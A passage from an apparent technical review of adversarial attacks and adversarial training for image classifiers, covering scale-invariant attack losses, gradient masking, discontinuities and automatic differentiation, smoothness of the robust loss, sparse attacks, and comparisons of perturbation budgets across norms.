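This ratio stays the same if you multiply all the logits by a positive constant or add a constant to them. It requires at least three classes and lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input. Bai and colleagues built their distributional attack on it. In the next table, the first logit belongs to the true class.

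| Logits | Total probability of wrong classes | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6, 2) | 0.018 | −4 | −0.5 |
| (100, 60, 20) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −40 | −0.5 |
| (1000, 600, 200) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴, stored as 0 in single precision | −400 | −0.5 |

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models trained for robustness under the max norm, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. A few models account for much of the difference. Neural Level Sets, for example, had 78.94% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but only about 40% under the margin loss. On a standard PGD-trained network, the cross-entropy attack was the strongest, leaving 44.6% accuracy compared with about 45.6% and 46.0% for the other two. Evaluators therefore have good reason to use more than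 one loss, as AutoAttack does.

### Choosing the scale for each input

Yu and Xu scale the logits by a different factor for each input. Their loss, MIFPE ("minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), multiplies the logits by c = T/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, and then takes the cross-entropy. The scaled gap is therefore always T. They set T = 1 because the relative error of the gradient was smallest near that value in a two-class calculation. The attack treats c as a constant when it computes the gradient.

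In July 2025, Yu, Xu and colleagues replaced this fixed value with one derived from the logits (*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*). They assume that the absolute rounding error has a fixed upper limit, so the relative error is smallest when the coefficient of the useful part of the gradient is largest. This coefficient depends on the kind of attack and on whether it has already succeeded. In the table, p₍₁₎ and z₍₁₎ are the highest scaled probability and the highest logit, t is the target class, and λ is the underflow threshold, 103.3 in single precision.

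| Attack | Current prediction | Coefficient | Best scaled gap T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Still correct | c(1 − p₍₁₎) | Where the coefficient peaks |
| Untargeted | Already wrong | c p₍₁₎ | The larger of 1 and λΔ/(z₍₁₎ − z_y) |
| Targeted | Not yet t | c(p₍₁₎ − p_t) | The larger of 1 and λΔ/(z₍₁₎ − z_t) |
| Targeted | Already t | c(1 − p₍₁₎) | Where the coefficient peaks |

For an untargeted attack on a correctly classified input, raising c increases the first factor but makes the model more confident, which reduces the second. The peak is where

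T* = ΔB(B − 1)/(−S),

with B = Σ exp(c(z_k − z₍₁₎)) and S = Σ (z_k − z₍₁₎) exp(c(z_k − z₍₁₎)). Both sums contain c and therefore T, so this is an equation to solve numerically rather than an explicit formula. For an attack that has succeeded without a target, or has not yet reached its target, the coefficient keeps growing with c. The only limit is the point at which the probability of the true or target class would underflow. The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes T* before every step.

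With two classes, while an untargeted attack is still failing, there is little to gain by changing T from 1. The coefficient is then proportional to T/(1 + e^T), which peaks at T = 1.28, and T = 1 gives 97% of the peak. With ten classes, if the nine wrong ones have equal logits, the peak moves to T = 2.1, and T = 1 gives 70% of it.

Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, with 100 steps of PGD for each loss. These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with AutoAttack's result, which takes at least 4,900 iterations, for comparison:

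| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model tested | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Neural Level Sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

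T-MIFPE was stronger than cross-entropy on every model in the study, usually by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 at this budget. Its advantage over MIFPE was never more than 0.2 points, and it was slightly weaker on two ImageNet models. It comes close to AutoAttack with a small fraction of the computation, except on models such as the one with MMA training, where the gap is more than seven points.

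These gains are better established than their explanation. Underflow clearly explains the gains on Neural Level Sets, where Yu and Xu measured gaps between the top two logits in the thousands, too large even for double precision. But when they ran PGD in half, single and double precision on a model whose gaps stayed below about 10, the measured robustness hardly changed. If rounding were the main problem there, double precision should have helped a lot. Rescaling also changes the direction of the exact gradient. With logits (10, 6, 2), the third class has 2% of the runner-up's weight in the cross-entropy gradient, and 37% after MIFPE rescaling. Yu and Xu found that attacks became stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient, so the improvement on ordinary robust models may come mostly from taking more of the wrong classes into account.

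### Gradient masking and failed attacks

Gradient masking requires both uninformative gradients and nearby adversarial inputs, so a zero gradient alone does not establish masking. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a zero gradient, but it has no adversarial inputs to mask. The saturated networks of Brendel and Bethge also had zero gradients, but adversarial inputs were easy to find with a better calculation.

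A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness at best. If the computed gradient was zero, it is no evidence at all, because the attack only tested the clean image again, so it helps to report how many perturbations were zero. A successful attack is conclusive evidence of vulnerability, however the attacker obtained the gradient. Brendel and Bethge could take gradients from an altered network because they checked the resulting images on the original one.

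Some comparisons can expose gradient masking. Rescaling the logits leaves every decision unchanged, so if it greatly changes accuracy under attack, as *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports for PGD, the change comes from the attack and not from the model's robustness. It is also a warning sign when an attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access, as Lee and Chandrakasan observed on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A model can pass such tests and still not be robust.

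Changing the loss helps only if the model itself has useful gradients. A defence with a discontinuous activation function kept more than 30% accuracy against Croce and Hein's gradient attacks with any of the three losses, but Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to about 20%.

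## What happens where the model, its gradient or the attack is discontinuous?

The fast gradient method uses the gradient at x to approximate the loss a short distance away. The gradient is not useful for this when the model's output jumps, because a derivative does not measure jumps. ReLU networks have only kinks, where the output is continuous but the gradient is not. Even if the model is smooth, the attack map can jump, which matters mainly for training.

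### Models whose output jumps

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The entries change only when the pixel value crosses a threshold, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

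An attacker can get around a discontinuous component q by using a smooth function g that is close to q. The forward pass still uses q, but the backward pass uses the derivative of g. For rounding, g can be the identity, as in the tests of CLEVER. For a thermometer entry, g can be a ramp that rises around the threshold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that using g in the forward pass as well can make the attack much less effective, because the attack then no longer uses the true loss.

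The original evaluation of thermometer encoding reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 0.031. Under an attack that used a smooth substitute for the encoding, it gave no measurable improvement over a standard model. Adversarial training with the encoding gave worse results than adversarial training alone.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a discontinuous activation function that they expected to resist substitution. It keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k = 1, two units output 0.50 and 0.49, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −2. The result is 1. If the second unit rises to 0.51, it replaces the first and the result is −1.02. The gradient at the starting point involves only the first unit, so it does not reflect this change.

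Xiao and colleagues prove that such jumps are dense in the input space if a layer with random weights is wide enough. The width must be of order (n/β) log(n/β), where n is the number of inputs divided by the fraction of units kept, and β is the squared length of the perturbation's component perpendicular to the input, divided by the squared length of the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a fifth of the units kept, this is about 60 million units if the unstated constant is 1. Ordinary layers are far narrower, so the theorem describes a tendency and does not directly cover the networks they tested. They also argue that jumps are sparse in the space of weights, which would explain why these networks train normally.

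Xiao and colleagues used a discontinuous activation to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than to remove them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the activation as deliberate gradient masking. Xiao and colleagues doubted that an attacker could succeed by substituting a smooth function for it, because the errors would accumulate from layer to layer. But Square Attack, which needs no gradient, did better than Croce and Hein's gradient attacks on a network with a discontinuous activation.

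Averaging the loss over nearby inputs can also reveal a jump. Suppose changing an input by δ changes the loss by −0.2δ, plus a jump of 1 once δ reaches 0.05. The slope at zero is −0.2, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to δ = −0.1 and raises the loss by 0.02, while moving to δ = 0.1 would raise it by 0.98. The average loss over a window of 0.1 on either side has slope 4.8 at the starting point, which gives the right direction. But estimating this average in high dimensions takes many evaluations of the model.

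### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

At a kink, the usual generalisation of the gradient is the Clarke subdifferential. This set contains every limit of gradients at points approaching the kink where the gradient exists, along with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1].

Automatic differentiation, the general technique behind backpropagation, does not always return a member of this set. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, wrote ReLU as three different TensorFlow programs:

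| Program | Derivative returned at t = 0 |
|---|---|
| relu(t) | 0 |
| relu(−t) + t | 1 |
| The average of the two programs above | 1/2 |

Subtracting the first program from the second gives a function that is zero everywhere, but its computed derivative at zero is 1. A programmer can add multiples of this function to make the software return any derivative at any chosen point without changing the model's output. For example, subtracting this function from t still gives t, but the computed derivative at t = 0 becomes 0, so FGSM would not move from there.

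In the earlier *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (2019), Bolte and Pauwels explain why such errors usually do little harm. They define a conservative field, which assigns a set of vectors to each point. Along any reasonable path, the dot product of any of these vectors with the path's velocity is the function's rate of change at almost every moment. They prove that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, and that the Clarke subdifferential is the smallest conservative field whose sets are convex. Automatic differentiation returns members of a conservative field, so the integral formula behind the smoothness bound still holds with computed gradients. However, the bound itself fails if the gradient jumps.

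The 2020 work also proves that stochastic gradient descent avoids these artificial stopping points during training for almost every starting point and step-size scale, provided the parameters stay bounded and the steps shrink suitably. A random start gives an attack similar protection at its first step, at least in exact arithmetic, but plain FGSM lacks this protection because it starts at a fixed input.

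*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) proves a stronger result for parameter gradients. If the network has bias parameters and the software chooses derivatives at kinks consistently, automatic differentiation always returns a member of the Clarke subdifferential. This result does not extend to input gradients. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example 2ReLU(x) − ⅓ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1/3 below zero and 2 above it. The Clarke subdifferential at zero is [1/3, 2], but the software returns 0. If each ReLU had an adjustable bias, slightly negative biases would make both inactive near zero, so 0 would be a limit of parameter gradients, but with the biases fixed, every nonzero input activates one of them.

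Rounding makes computations land exactly on kinks more often than the theory suggests. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) varied the derivative used for ReLU at zero. In single precision, the choice considerably changed the output of backpropagation about half the time. For plain stochastic gradient descent, 0 seemed to work best, and batch normalisation reduced the effect of the choice.

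Kinks that the attack crosses are a separate problem, because the gradient can be correct at x but no longer correct by the end of the step. Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units in a small CIFAR-10 network on or off. It also changed which input was largest in 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only their largest input. They replaced both kinds of unit with smooth versions in the backward pass and attacked again wherever the original attack had failed. At ε = 4/255, this lowered accuracy under FGSM by 10 points, to 39.69%, for their SVHN WideResNet and by 6 points, to 15.87%, for their CIFAR-10 WideResNet. Accuracy under PGD changed by only about 0.3 points on SVHN and not at all on CIFAR-10. PGD takes shorter steps, so fewer units switch before it computes the next gradient.

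### When the attack jumps but the model does not

The FGM step equals ε times the gradient of the dual norm at g, so it jumps where the dual norm is not differentiable. Under the max norm, this happens when an entry of g changes sign. If g changes from (3, 0.01) to (3, −0.01), the second coordinate of the FGSM perturbation moves from ε to −ε. Under the ℓ1 norm, the step jumps when a different entry becomes the largest in absolute value. If g changes from (3, 2.99) to (3, 3.01), the entire perturbation moves from the first coordinate to the second. The ℓ2 step jumps only where g is zero.

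Under any norm, a small change in the parameters can make the worst-case attack jump from one input to another. This happens when the loss has two separate peaks within the perturbation set and the change makes the lower peak the higher one. The robust loss is still continuous, because the two peaks are equally high at the switch.

The surrogate loss of a weaker attack can be discontinuous. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the loss by aδ − δ|δ|, where a is a parameter and ε = 1. FGSM sets δ = 1 when a is slightly above zero, which lowers the loss by almost 1, and δ = −1 when a is slightly below zero, which raises the loss by just over 1. The surrogate loss therefore jumps by 2 as a passes through zero, although the worst perturbation is δ = −1 on both sides.

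Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the effect on training with a single weight θ, the input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker raises x if θ is positive and lowers it if θ is negative, so the worst input jumps from 1 − ε to 1 + ε as θ passes through zero. The robust loss is

log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)).

It equals log 2 at θ = 0 for every ε, but its slope there depends on the side:

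| ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 | Where the robust loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | As θ goes to −∞ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | As θ goes to −∞ |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | At θ = 0 |

With ε = 1.2 the attacker can change the sign of the input, so the model does best by ignoring the input. Liu and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers with three or more classes, setting all weights to zero also minimises the robust loss once the budget is large enough. The classifier then gives the same output for every input.

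### What Danskin's theorem allows

Adversarial training normally finds a perturbed input, holds it fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the parameters. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is correct. Let

φ(θ) = max L(θ, δ) over all δ in a set B.

The theorem requires B to be closed and bounded, L to be continuous, and L to have a gradient in θ that is continuous in both θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes in a direction h is

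φ′(θ; h) = max ⟨∇_θ L(θ, δ*), h⟩ over all maximisers δ*.

If there is only one maximiser δ*, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇_θ L(θ, δ*), so holding the perturbation fixed at δ* gives the correct gradient. If L is convex in θ, the subdifferential of φ is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients at the maximisers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this convex version.

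*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which established PGD training, claimed that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the robust loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in which the step raises the robust loss however small the learning rate is.

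In the one-weight model, for example, every perturbation gives the same loss at θ = 0, so all of them are maximisers, including δ = 0. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 0 is 0.5, so a gradient descent step would lower θ. But when ε = 1.2, θ = 0 already minimises the robust loss, so lowering θ raises it.

The same can happen even when a better direction exists. Suppose two maximisers have parameter gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A step against either gradient raises the loss at the other maximiser, but a step along (0, −1) lowers the loss at both. Finding such a direction requires more than one maximiser, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that there can be infinitely many. Latorre and colleagues' method approximates the steepest descent direction from a finite number of them. They acknowledge that ordinary PGD training still works better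 for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and that current theory does not explain why.

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attack finds a true maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the training gradient can be misleading if the attack stops well short of one, as it often does in practice. The 2017 work partly addresses this for local maxima by applying the theorem to a smaller perturbation set in which the local maximum is the highest point. Training then reduces the loss over this smaller set, but not necessarily over the full one. ReLU networks also violate the theorem's differentiability assumption.

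### How smooth is the robust loss?

Liu and colleagues measure how much the attack roughens the loss. They assume that ∇_θℓ is Lipschitz in the parameters, with constant L_θθ, and in the input, with constant L_θx. The gradient of the robust loss then satisfies

‖∇ℓ_*(θ₁) − ∇ℓ_*(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx.

The last term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the gradient can jump. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. In the one-weight model, the parameter gradient changes with x at rate 1/2 when θ = 0, so the last term is ε, which equals the difference between the two slopes in the table.

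They conclude that training gradients need not vanish. For stochastic gradient descent with a suitable constant step size, they prove that the probability of a gradient larger than γεL_θx is eventually below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for γ of at least 2. At γ = 10 this is about 5%. This upper bound allows large gradients but does not prove that they occur. As a remedy, they propose raising and lowering ε periodically during training.

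Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) point out in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that the bound does not account for how the perturbed input depends on the parameters θ. If the perturbed input is a Lipschitz function of θ with constant C, the last term becomes CL_θx‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, and the jump disappears. They then ask when this condition holds.

For a linear model with two classes, whether the worst perturbation changes continuously with the weights θ depends on the norm. The worst ℓ2 perturbation is −εyθ/‖θ‖₂, which is Lipschitz in θ with constant ε/θ_min as long as ‖θ‖₂ ≥ θ_min. The worst max-norm perturbation is constant while every weight keeps its sign and jumps when a weight changes sign. With ε = 0.1, changing the weights from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) moves the ℓ2 example by 0.002 and the max-norm example by 0.2.

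For nonlinear models, Kanai and colleagues apply the implicit function theorem to a local maximum of the loss:

- If the maximum is inside the perturbation set and every eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix is at most −c, the perturbed input is locally Lipschitz in the parameters, with constant L_θx/c.
- If it is on the boundary, a similar result holds for the ℓ2 norm under a corresponding condition. The proof fails for the max norm, which is not twice differentiable.

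The proof fails for max-norm attacks, but not all of them jump when the parameters change slightly. If the worst input is a corner of the perturbation set and no gradient entry is zero there, that corner remains a local maximum after such a change. The results for both norms are only local, because a different local maximum can become the highest.

The formula L_θx/c suggests that flattening the loss in the input, as many defences do, can make the robust loss less smooth in the parameters, because it can make c smaller.

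Kanai and colleagues smoothed the loss with EntropySGD, a training method that averages over nearby parameter values. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2% for a ResNet-18 and from 51.9% to 53.3% for a WideResNet. On SVHN, it raised accuracy under PGD from 53.1% to 59.1%. The method also reduced overfitting, so smoother optimisation may not account for the whole improvement.

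### Sparse attacks

A sparse attack may change only a few pixels, but each by any amount within the valid range. Researchers call the number of changed entries the ℓ0 norm, although it is not a true norm and its perturbation sets are not convex. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that these attacks make the training loss especially rough.

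Their bound on the change in the gradient includes the distance between the worst perturbations before and after a parameter update. At common CIFAR-10 training budgets, the ℓ2 distance between two allowed perturbations is at most 26.8 for a sparse attack on 120 pixels, 6.9 for an ℓ1 budget of 24, 3.5 for a max-norm budget of 8/255 and 1 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They measured higher curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters for sparse attacks than for the other three, even when the attacker could change only one pixel.

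Single-step training failed in this setting. One such network had 77.5% accuracy on clean images, 90.4% under the single-step attack and 0% under Sparse-AutoAttack, a strong combination of sparse attacks. Scaling down the single-step perturbations never reduced accuracy below 69.1%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the problem was which pixels the single step changed, not how much it changed them.

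They smoothed the loss in two ways. Soft labels give some probability to classes other than the true one, and a trade-off loss combines the clean loss with the loss under attack. TRADES, an existing training method, does both by using the model's prediction on the clean image as the label for the perturbed image. Their final method adds random noise to the training images and uses soft labels based on a running average of past predictions. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack limited to 20 pixels.

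| Training method | Attack steps | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1 | 0.0% | not reported |
| Standard adversarial training | 20 | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| TRADES | 1 | 31.0% | not reported |
| TRADES | 20 | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| TRADES with noise and averaged labels | 1 | 63.0% | 50 min |
| TRADES with noise and averaged labels | 20 | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |

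With these additions, single-step training came within 2.5 points of the 20-step version in less than a sixth of the time. The results only partly fit the theory. According to the theorems, the trade-off loss reduces jumps in the gradient, while soft labels only limit how fast the loss itself changes. But adding only the trade-off loss to single-step training gave 2.6% accuracy, while adding only averaged soft labels gave 29.3%.

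### Convergence against any attack map

The loss can get close to its minimum even when the gradient jumps. In the one-weight model with ε = 1.2, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 never settles, and the gradient's magnitude almost never falls below 0.1. But after the first few steps, θ stays between about −0.11 and 0.01, where the robust loss is within about 0.011 of its minimum.

Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for wide ReLU networks. It holds for any attack map, even if the attack is weak or its output jumps when the parameters change. For any tolerance τ, the lowest surrogate loss reached during training is, with high probability, at most τ above the best robust loss in a neighbourhood of the initial parameters. This neighbourhood keeps each trained weight matrix within R/√m of its initial value, where m is the width of the network. The algorithm projects the weights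 back into the neighbourhood after every update.

The proof borrows from online learning, in which a learner repeatedly chooses parameters and an opponent then chooses the loss function. Here the attack is the opponent, and at step t it perturbs the inputs using the current parameters θ_t. With those perturbed inputs held fixed, the average training loss is a function ℓ_t of the parameters alone. A wide network is nearly linear in its parameters close to initialisation, so ℓ_t is nearly convex there.

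Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest robust loss in the neighbourhood, η the learning rate and G a bound on the size of the gradients. If ℓ_t were exactly convex, each update would satisfy

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η(ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*)) + η²G².

Adding these inequalities over T steps cancels the intermediate distances. If D is the initial distance from θ*, then

average of [ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*)] ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

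The right-hand side is small when η is small and T is large. The departure from convexity adds an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

By definition, ℓ_t(θ_t) is the surrogate loss at step t. The attack computed its perturbed inputs for θ_t, but they are also allowed inputs for θ*, so ℓ_t(θ*) cannot exceed the robust loss of θ*. The average surrogate loss over the T steps, and hence the lowest, is therefore at most slightly above the best robust loss. The attack map need not be continuous, because the proof does not compare the attack's outputs at different parameter values.

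The required width is of order

max(R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, d²),

where H is the number of layers. Halving the tolerance multiplies the first term by 128, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. With R = 1, H = 10 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 10²³ units per layer if the unstated constant is 1. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, a width of order R⁴/τ² is enough and the projection is unnecessary. Both results assume that the inputs and their perturbations lie on the unit sphere.

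The theorem is useful only if the neighbourhood contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues prove that it does for two-layer networks if R is large enough, under an assumption about which functions such networks can represent. The required R can grow exponentially with the input dimension d. They also show that robustness needs more capacity. Any family of classifiers that can robustly fit every labelling of n well-separated points must have a VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, of at least order nd, whereas order n log n is enough without robustness.

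The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, because the proof bounds the loss only on the inputs this attack produces. If the attack map returns x unchanged, the theorem describes ordinary training and guarantees only a low clean loss. If the attack always finds the worst input, the guarantee covers every allowed perturbation of the training inputs. If training uses an attack between these extremes, such as FGSM, a different attack may still find a much higher loss. Gao and colleagues leave open whether training against one attack can guarantee a low loss under a larger family of attacks.

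## How do perturbations under different norms compare?

The same ε allows very different changes under different norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. With a budget of ε = 0.5 under the max norm, an attacker can set every value to 0.5, which turns the image a uniform grey. Under the ℓ1 norm, the same budget lets the attacker change one value by 0.5, or every value by about 1/24 of one step on the 0–255 scale. Any comparison between norms therefore depends on how the researcher matches the budgets.

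### Ways to match budgets

For any perturbation with d coordinates,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖_∞ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d ‖δ‖_∞.

At equal radius, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the max-norm ball. An ℓ2 ball needs radius ε√d to contain the max-norm ball of radius ε, and an ℓ1 ball needs radius εd. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4.

These constants limit what robustness under one norm guarantees under another. A model that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 also withstands every max-norm perturbation up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. A model that withstands every max-norm perturbation of 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations only up to length 8/255, about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

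Equal radius is rarely a useful comparison, and researchers have used others. One is to give the steps the same ℓ2 length. A sign step that moves every coordinate by ε has length ε√d, while an ℓ1 step on a single coordinate has length ε. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, instead set

ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p),

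which is the ℓp norm of a perturbation that moves every coordinate by ε_∞.

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) compares max-norm and ℓ2 balls of equal volume. On CIFAR-10, a max-norm radius of 0.03 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.8. The paper proves that the fraction of volume the two balls share shrinks to zero as the input dimension d grows. A random point in a max-norm ball of radius ε typically has length 0.58ε√d, because the average square of a uniform number between −1 and 1 is 1/3. The ℓ2 ball of equal volume has a radius of only about 0.48ε√d, so in high dimensions almost every such point lies outside it. For CIFAR-10, the bound in the proof puts the shared fraction at about 10⁻¹³ or less.

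### What one step gains

FGM raises the linearised loss by the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, so the increase depends on the gradient's shape as well as the budget. The table compares two extreme gradients with d = 3,072, each with ℓ2 norm 1. The even gradient has entries of equal size, while the concentrated gradient has one large entry and others that are negligible but not zero. Each cell lists values for the max, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms in that order, with the max-norm budget fixed at 8/255.

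| How the budgets match | Budgets | Gain, even gradient | Gain, concentrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal radius | 0.031, 0.031, 0.031 | 1.74, 0.031, 0.0006 | 0.031, 0.031, 0.031 |
| Equal ℓ2 length of the step | 0.031, 1.74, 1.74 | 1.74, 1.74, 0.031 | 0.031, 1.74, 1.74 |
| Equal volume | 0.031, 0.84, 35.5 | 1.74, 0.84, 0.64 | 0.031, 0.84, 35.5 |
| Equal change per coordinate | 0.031, 1.74, 96.4 | 1.74, 1.74, 1.74 | 0.031, 1.74, 96.4 |
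| Common practice | 0.031, 0.5, 12 | 1.74, 0.5, 0.22 | 0.031, 0.5, 12 |

With commonly used budgets, the max-norm attack gains eight times as much as the ℓ1 attack on the even gradient, but the ℓ1 attack gains nearly 400 times as much as the max-norm attack on the concentrated one, so neither norm is inherently stronger. The largest ℓ1 and ℓ2 gains in the last column are impossible for images, because a single pixel value cannot change by more than 1.

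### Dependence on the number of inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the effect of a max-norm attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, if the average size of the weights stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, and they find that the effect then grows in proportion to √d.

Let m be the typical size of a gradient entry, so that ‖g‖_q is about d^(1/q) m. With their choice of budget, the first-order gain is

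ε_p ‖g‖_q ≈ ε_∞ d^(1/p) d^(1/q) m = ε_∞ d m,

whichever norm the attacker uses. The gain stays constant only if m shrinks as fast as 1/d.

At the start of training, the weights of a unit with n inputs are random numbers with mean zero and variance 2/n. Backpropagation computes each gradient entry at a layer's input as a sum over the units that are switched on, multiplying each unit's own gradient by a weight. Half the units are on and the weights are uncorrelated, so the expected square of each entry is

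(2/n) × ½ × (squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient at the layer's output).

Adding up the n entries gives the squared norm at the output. Each layer, whatever its width, therefore preserves the expected squared length of the gradient, so its squared length at the image does not depend on d. If the gradient is spread evenly over d coordinates, each entry is of order 1/√d, and the gain is of order ε_∞√d. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and the gain by 8.

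The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each ReLU passes half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- The weights have mean zero and variance 2/n, are independent between layers and are uncorrelated within a unit.
- All input coordinates have equivalent connections to the output. This holds exactly for fully connected networks and nearly so for convolutional ones, apart from effects at the image border.

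Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, fall outside the theorem.

Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy was the same at every size. PGD training weakened the dependence on size and, with large enough training perturbations, removed it, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

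They repeated the experiment on 256-pixel photographs from ImageNet, grouped into 12 classes, shrinking the images instead of enlarging them. Larger images were again more vulnerable, but PGD training achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

There are several reasons not to treat the √d rule as a law. The experiments on image size limited perturbations to 0.08% of the pixel range, about 39 times smaller than 8/255, and the linear approximation is most accurate for such small steps. In principle, a network could also keep the gradient's ℓ1 norm from growing by first averaging each block of copied pixels, which would divide each gradient entry among the copies. A larger loss gradient need not mean more errors, since multiplying the logits by a positive constant changes the gradient but not the network's decisions. Architecture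 can also matter more than the theorem suggests, as the extremely deep random networks of Bartlett and colleagues show.

### Comparisons on the same model

At equal ℓ2 length, the sign step raises the linearised loss by

‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂)

times as much as the ℓ2 step. This ratio never exceeds 1. It is about 0.8 if the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, and lower if a few entries dominate.

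The CIFAR-10 results of Huang and colleagues, like their MNIST results given earlier, agree with this. They attacked networks with perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5. A normally trained network kept 51.0% accuracy under the sign step and 42.0% under the ℓ2 step. With batch normalisation the accuracies were much closer, at 76.5% and 74.7%. Each comparison uses the same model and perturbation length, so the difference comes from the direction alone.

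When attacks under different norms use their customary budgets, the choice of budgets can determine which attack appears strongest. In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack on three robust ImageNet models under three norms, with budgets of 0.015 for the max norm, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 6 for ℓ1. One model kept 37.9% accuracy under the max norm, 65.0% under ℓ2 and 44.4% under ℓ1, and the other two showed the same order. But the max-norm budget allows every one of an image's 150,528 values to change by 0.015, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 5.8, or 23 times the ℓ2 budget.

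Tran and colleagues also propose an attack that chooses a norm separately for each pixel. It lowered accuracy further on all three models, but it gives each group of pixels its own full budget, so the combined perturbation can exceed all three limits.

### Why the ℓ1 norm is difficult

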